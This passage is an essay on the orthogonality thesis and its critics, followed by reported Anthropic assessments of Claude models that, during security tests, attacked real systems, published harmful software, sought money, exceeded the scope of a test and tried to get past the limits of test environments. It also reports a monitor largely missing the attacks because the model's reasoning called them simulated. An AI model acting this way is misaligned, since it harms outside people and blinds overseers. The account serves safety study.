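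They are right about AlphaGo and that the argument must use one meaning of intelligence throughout. But the list doesn't distinguish having a thought from acting on it. A machine that planned to bribe people would need to understand honour and promises quite well, as confidence tricksters do. The orthogonality thesis requires only that this understanding might not change the machine's goal.

Müller and Cannon briefly consider this possibility, which they call moral insight without moral motivation. They reply that philosophers disagree about whether anyone can really know that something is right without being motivated to do it, and that writers who rely on the idea have to defend it. They also accept that a highly capable instrumental AI could cause great damage if people designed or used it badly, and that existential risk from AI is worth investigating.

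### Whether reflection would change the goal

*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) responds to this challenge. Häggström agrees that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its final goal, and thinks it sometimes would. But it would have to judge any alternative by its current goal, because it has no other standard. A paperclip maximiser considering whether to protect ecosystems instead would compare the two goals by how many paperclips each would lead to, so it would almost always keep the goal it had.

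In Häggström's one exception, a more powerful machine promises the maximiser 10^17 paperclips if it adopts the new goal, and threatens to destroy all the paperclips it can find if the maximiser refuses. The maximiser agrees to change its goal, but does so for the sake of paperclips. Häggström concludes that all the reasoning in such stories is instrumental, so the standard argument does not depend on a second kind of intelligence.

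In discussing AlphaGo+++, Häggström distinguishes being able to consider a claim from being able to accept it as true. A very intelligent machine can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but its intelligence makes it less likely to believe it. If "better" means only "better for winning at Go", the claim that it is better to keep promises is false for this machine, and intelligence would help it reject the claim. If "better" means something else, such as following the Ten Commandments, the machine can agree that killing breaks them and still have no reason to care.

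This reply fails if morality is objective in a strong sense. Häggström says this would require that there are moral facts, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that anyone who knows them will act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and doubts that it holds, but cannot rule it out. The standard argument concludes only that there is a risk, so a chance that the Tall Order holds would reduce the risk without removing it. Even if the Tall Order held, people might not be safe, because the true morality could require something terrible for them.

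Häggström also admits that the reasoning is slightly circular. It assumes that a machine can have a fixed final goal, which is part of what Müller and Cannon dispute. People do seem to change their deepest goals by thinking about them. Häggström suggests this may mean they are confused about what they want, but gives little evidence for it.

The circularity matters more for today's systems than for a chess robot. Training gives a language model many tendencies of different strengths, rather than an explicit utility function to maximise. These tendencies can conflict, and later training can change them. Such a model may be more like a person trying to decide what matters than like a paperclip maximiser, so the argument that it would protect its goal is weaker. But if the model's tendencies come from training, greater intelligence doesn't guarantee that they are good.

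### What Claude models did in security tests

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. In each test, the model had to find a hidden piece of information on a target machine. According to the instructions, there was no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open. The seven runs involved each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours.

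In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public repository, and other people's computers installed it. The model also tried to find money to pay for a phone number, which it needed to register an email address. This is a small real example of the behaviour Omohundro described, since nobody had told the model to acquire money. But Anthropic found no sign in any of the runs that the models had goals beyond the assigned exercise or tried to hide what they had done.

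Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that everything it saw was a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was not. Anthropic first accepted this as an honest mistake but changed its view after further experiments. When researchers showed separate copies of the model the same evidence one piece at a time, without the rest of the task, the copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. When researchers reran the incident with clearer signs that the surroundings were real, the model acknowledged more often that it might do harm, but it behaved in much the same way and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

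Anthropic calls the two faults biased reasoning and recklessness. The model interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue, and it kept trying to finish the task even when this could cause harm. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often in reruns that hinted it had no permission. An internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, stopped as soon as it realised that the systems were real. Its stopping may have been luck, because it continued the attack in most reruns.

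Anthropic also tested newer models in simulations.

| Test | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took a severely harmful action in a recreated exercise | about 80% | about 30% | about 30% |
| Tried to get past the limits of its test environment in coding tasks | 59% | 15% | 0% |
| Average score for biased reasoning, from 1 (best) to 10 | about 4 | about 1.7 | about 1.6 |

In the recreated exercise, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the 30 percent figure is hard to interpret.

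A separate report, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), covers tests of Mythos 5 by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In this case, the testers had deliberately allowed internet access.

### Loosemore's claim after the tests

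These results count against the hopeful part of Loosemore's argument. Mythos 5 can program, reason and understand ordinary language, and its design is much closer to the kind he trusted than the kind he feared. By his account, it should have noticed that its conclusion was unsound and reconsidered. Instead it explained away the evidence for hours. Knowing in general that it can be wrong doesn't seem to be enough to make a system, or a person, doubt a convenient conclusion.

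Loosemore could answer that his claim was about a machine able to outwit all of humanity, and Mythos 5 is not one. This is fair, but it makes the claim difficult to test, because he could say that any machine that failed to correct itself was not yet intelligent enough. He could also point out that nothing here resembles the dopamine drip. The models had instructions to attack something and attacked the wrong thing. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use.

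The incidents don't perfectly fit his opponents' account either, in which the machine sees the facts clearly but doesn't care what people meant. Mythos 5 seems to have cared a little, since unambiguous evidence stopped it, but its task apparently distorted its view of the facts. Neither side had paid much attention to this possibility, because both assumed that a highly intelligent machine would judge its situation correctly.

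A training experiment provides the most useful result for the orthogonality thesis, the claim that any goal can go with any level of intelligence. Anthropic took a half-trained version of Mythos 5 and trained one copy further on behaving well, including on impossible tasks that rewarded it only for accepting failure. That copy scored 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the finished Mythos 5. Anthropic had left early versions of such tasks out of the finished model's training, partly because of weak evidence that they made it lazy, and now considers this a mistake. So two systems with the same origin and presumably similar abilities can behave quite differently depending on what their makers reward. This falls far short of proving the thesis, but it suggests that good behaviour doesn't come automatically with ability.

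A more capable model could be better at telling a real network from a simulated one and still be willing to do harm to finish a task. Its makers may also find that willingness harder to detect. One of Anthropic's monitoring programs flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, because the reasoning led it to classify the activity as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. Anthropic expects that future models may also recognise tests and behave better in them than elsewhere, and it describes making extremely powerful models reliably safe as an unsolved problem.
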